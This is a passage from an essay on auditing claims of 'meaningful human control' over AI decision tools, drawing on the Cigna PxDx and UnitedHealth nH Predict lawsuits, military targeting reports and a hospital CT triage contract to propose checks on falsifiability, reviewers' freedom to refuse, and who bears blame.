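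For the head CT tool, the remaining claim should be that patients with flagged bleeds get treatment sooner and that the others come to no serious harm by waiting. The hospital can test both parts.

### Ask what would make the organisation withdraw the label

If a phrase describes something, some possible fact would make it false. In its motion to dismiss, Cigna argued that PxDx "allows" its medical directors to review claims. A doctor who never reviews a claim is still allowed to, so no record of what doctors did could contradict this. Cigna later stated that the directors look at the code and the policy before agreeing, which is a better description because it might be checked against a log of their screens.

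UnitedHealth has an internal AI Review Board, and the court ordered the company to hand over documents about its oversight of nH Predict. An outsider should check these documents for a condition that would have made the board suspend the program, such as losing a certain share of appeals. If the board never had such a condition, the board's existence is weak evidence of control.

The army's statement could also be false, since 20-second checks would be hard to reconcile with independent verification. But the records are secret, so only the army can withdraw the claim.

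The hospital can ask the vendor this question before signing the contract. For example, the vendor might agree to stop using the phrase "under meaningful human control" if radiologists correct fewer than 30% of misses in a test with planted errors. The 30% figure is invented and open to negotiation. If the vendor can't name any result that would count against the phrase, the hospital should treat it as advertising.

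### Ask whether the person can refuse

A reviewer may have the formal power to disagree and still be penalised for using it. ProPublica reported that Cigna's medical directors received a monthly scorecard showing how many PxDx cases they had cleared. One former doctor said that signing 50 denials took ten seconds. A doctor who opened the files instead would soon fall behind. ProPublica didn't report that Cigna had punished anyone for this, so the scorecard is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove there was a penalty.

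The plaintiffs suing UnitedHealth allege that employees risked losing their jobs if they departed from nH Predict's estimates of how long patients' stays would last. The health news site STAT reported in 2023 that managers set targets for keeping stays close to those estimates. The court ordered UnitedHealth to produce records, going back to November 2017, on evaluation, pay and discipline for the staff who make recommendations about this care. These records may be better evidence on the question than any policy document, since they can show what happened to people who disagreed.

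One of the Israeli officers said superiors constantly pressed for more targets. Under that pressure, slow checking can look like poor performance even if nobody forbids it.

An auditor can ask each organisation for its last ten refusals and ask what happened to the people who made them. If there are none, the auditor should find out whether the system was always right or whether people had too much to lose by refusing. At the hospital, the auditor could use the log to check whether radiologists who often move unflagged scans up the list also read fewer scans per shift, and whether their managers complain about it.

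### Ask who bears the blame when the system errs

Cigna's denial letters carry a medical director's signature, so a patient learns that doctor's name but not who wrote the list. This looks like a moral crumple zone. However, the patients sued the company rather than the doctors, so Cigna has to defend the process in court despite the doctors' signatures.

Who pays for an error is a separate question from who is to blame for it. Van Terheyden waited seven months for the outside reviewer's decision. Cigna reportedly expected only 5% of patients to appeal a PxDx denial, so most patients who were wrongly denied would pay the bill themselves. ProPublica later reported that a congressional committee chair, Cathy McMorris Rodgers, had written to Cigna with this concern, citing a different kind of Cigna review in which about 80% of denials were overturned. She added the qualifier "if these figures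 are at all illustrative", since they didn't come from PxDx.

At UnitedHealth, it is more likely that no one will be blamed than that one person will be. The company told the court that thousands of current and former employees had taken part in decisions to end coverage. If each handled one step, none may have had enough control to answer for the result.

The army's answer carries the risk Elish described. If its directives required analysts to verify every target, a wrongful strike looks like an analyst's failure to follow them, and whoever demanded more targets or accepted a 10% error rate is less likely to be blamed.

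The hospital should check whether the contract makes the clinician responsible for "all decisions made with the assistance of the product". Under such a clause, the radiologist would answer for a patient who waited too long, even if a software update had changed the order of the list and no one had told the department. The vendor should bear the blame for changes that only it could make.

### A labelling gap, a failure in practice or fraud

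None of the four checks shows whether anybody lied. The same facts could fit several explanations, and establishing each one takes different evidence. The table uses the Cigna case, whose central facts are still in dispute.

| Problem | What would have to be true | Evidence to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling gap | People at Cigna treated a doctor's sign-off as enough to justify the denials, without asking whether the denials were justified | Approval documents that mention the doctors but not patients' needs |
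| Failure in practice | Cigna clearly required a proper review, and its doctors didn't carry one out | Instructions to consider each claim, and logs showing that doctors didn't |
| Fraud | Cigna knew that its description of the review was false and used it to mislead people | Messages showing that managers knew, and statements that patients relied on |

A former Cigna official told ProPublica that colleagues had thought the system might fall into a legal grey zone, but that the legal department had approved it. If that is accurate, it is some evidence against fraud, because people whose lawyers have approved a system may sincerely believe it is legal. It fits a labelling gap well, since they could have believed that the law required only a signature. The plaintiffs also don't have to prove dishonesty for every claim. Drozd noted that their argument about who may deny care under California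 law doesn't depend on fraud.

Even a careful review would not have ruled out a labelling gap. If Cigna's doctors had spent ten minutes on every claim, a patient could still have objected that the list was wrong, and "a doctor reviewed it" would not have answered that objection.

### What labels are good for

Hille and colleagues accept that treating meaningful human control as a label can help people discuss where someone should be able to intervene, and that designers can then build those points into a system. An engineer who has to justify the words "human control" may add a way to hold a scan in place when nobody would otherwise have requested one. Labels also direct people's attention, since 1.2 seconds per claim might have seemed merely efficient without the idea that a person should decide.

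The insurance cases supply a stronger defence, because in both the patients are using the company's own words against it. The contract claims against UnitedHealth rest on its written promise that physicians would make the decisions. Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) reported that the claims against Cigna went forward given its own requirement that a human doctor evaluate the need for care. If the insurers had promised nothing, the patients would have had much less to sue over, so patients might be worse off if companies stopped talking about human control.

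This defence works better for some labels than for others. If a company promises that "physicians will make the decision", a court can check whether they did. "Under meaningful human control" is too vague for a court to check this way. An EU directive addresses a similar problem with environmental claims. Since 27 September 2026, it has prohibited traders from calling a product "eco-friendly" or making similar generic claims to consumers unless they can demonstrate excellent environmental performance. The directive doesn't cover claims about human control, but a buyer can write the same rule into a contract.

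The hospital could therefore let the vendor keep the phrase if the contract ties it to specific promises. The vendor might guarantee the hospital's existing rule on scans marked as urgent, and agree not to change the tool's threshold without written approval from the head of radiology. If the vendor breaks either promise, the hospital can stop paying. The board still has to decide whether the hospital should be using the tool at all, by comparing the tool with the second radiologist.
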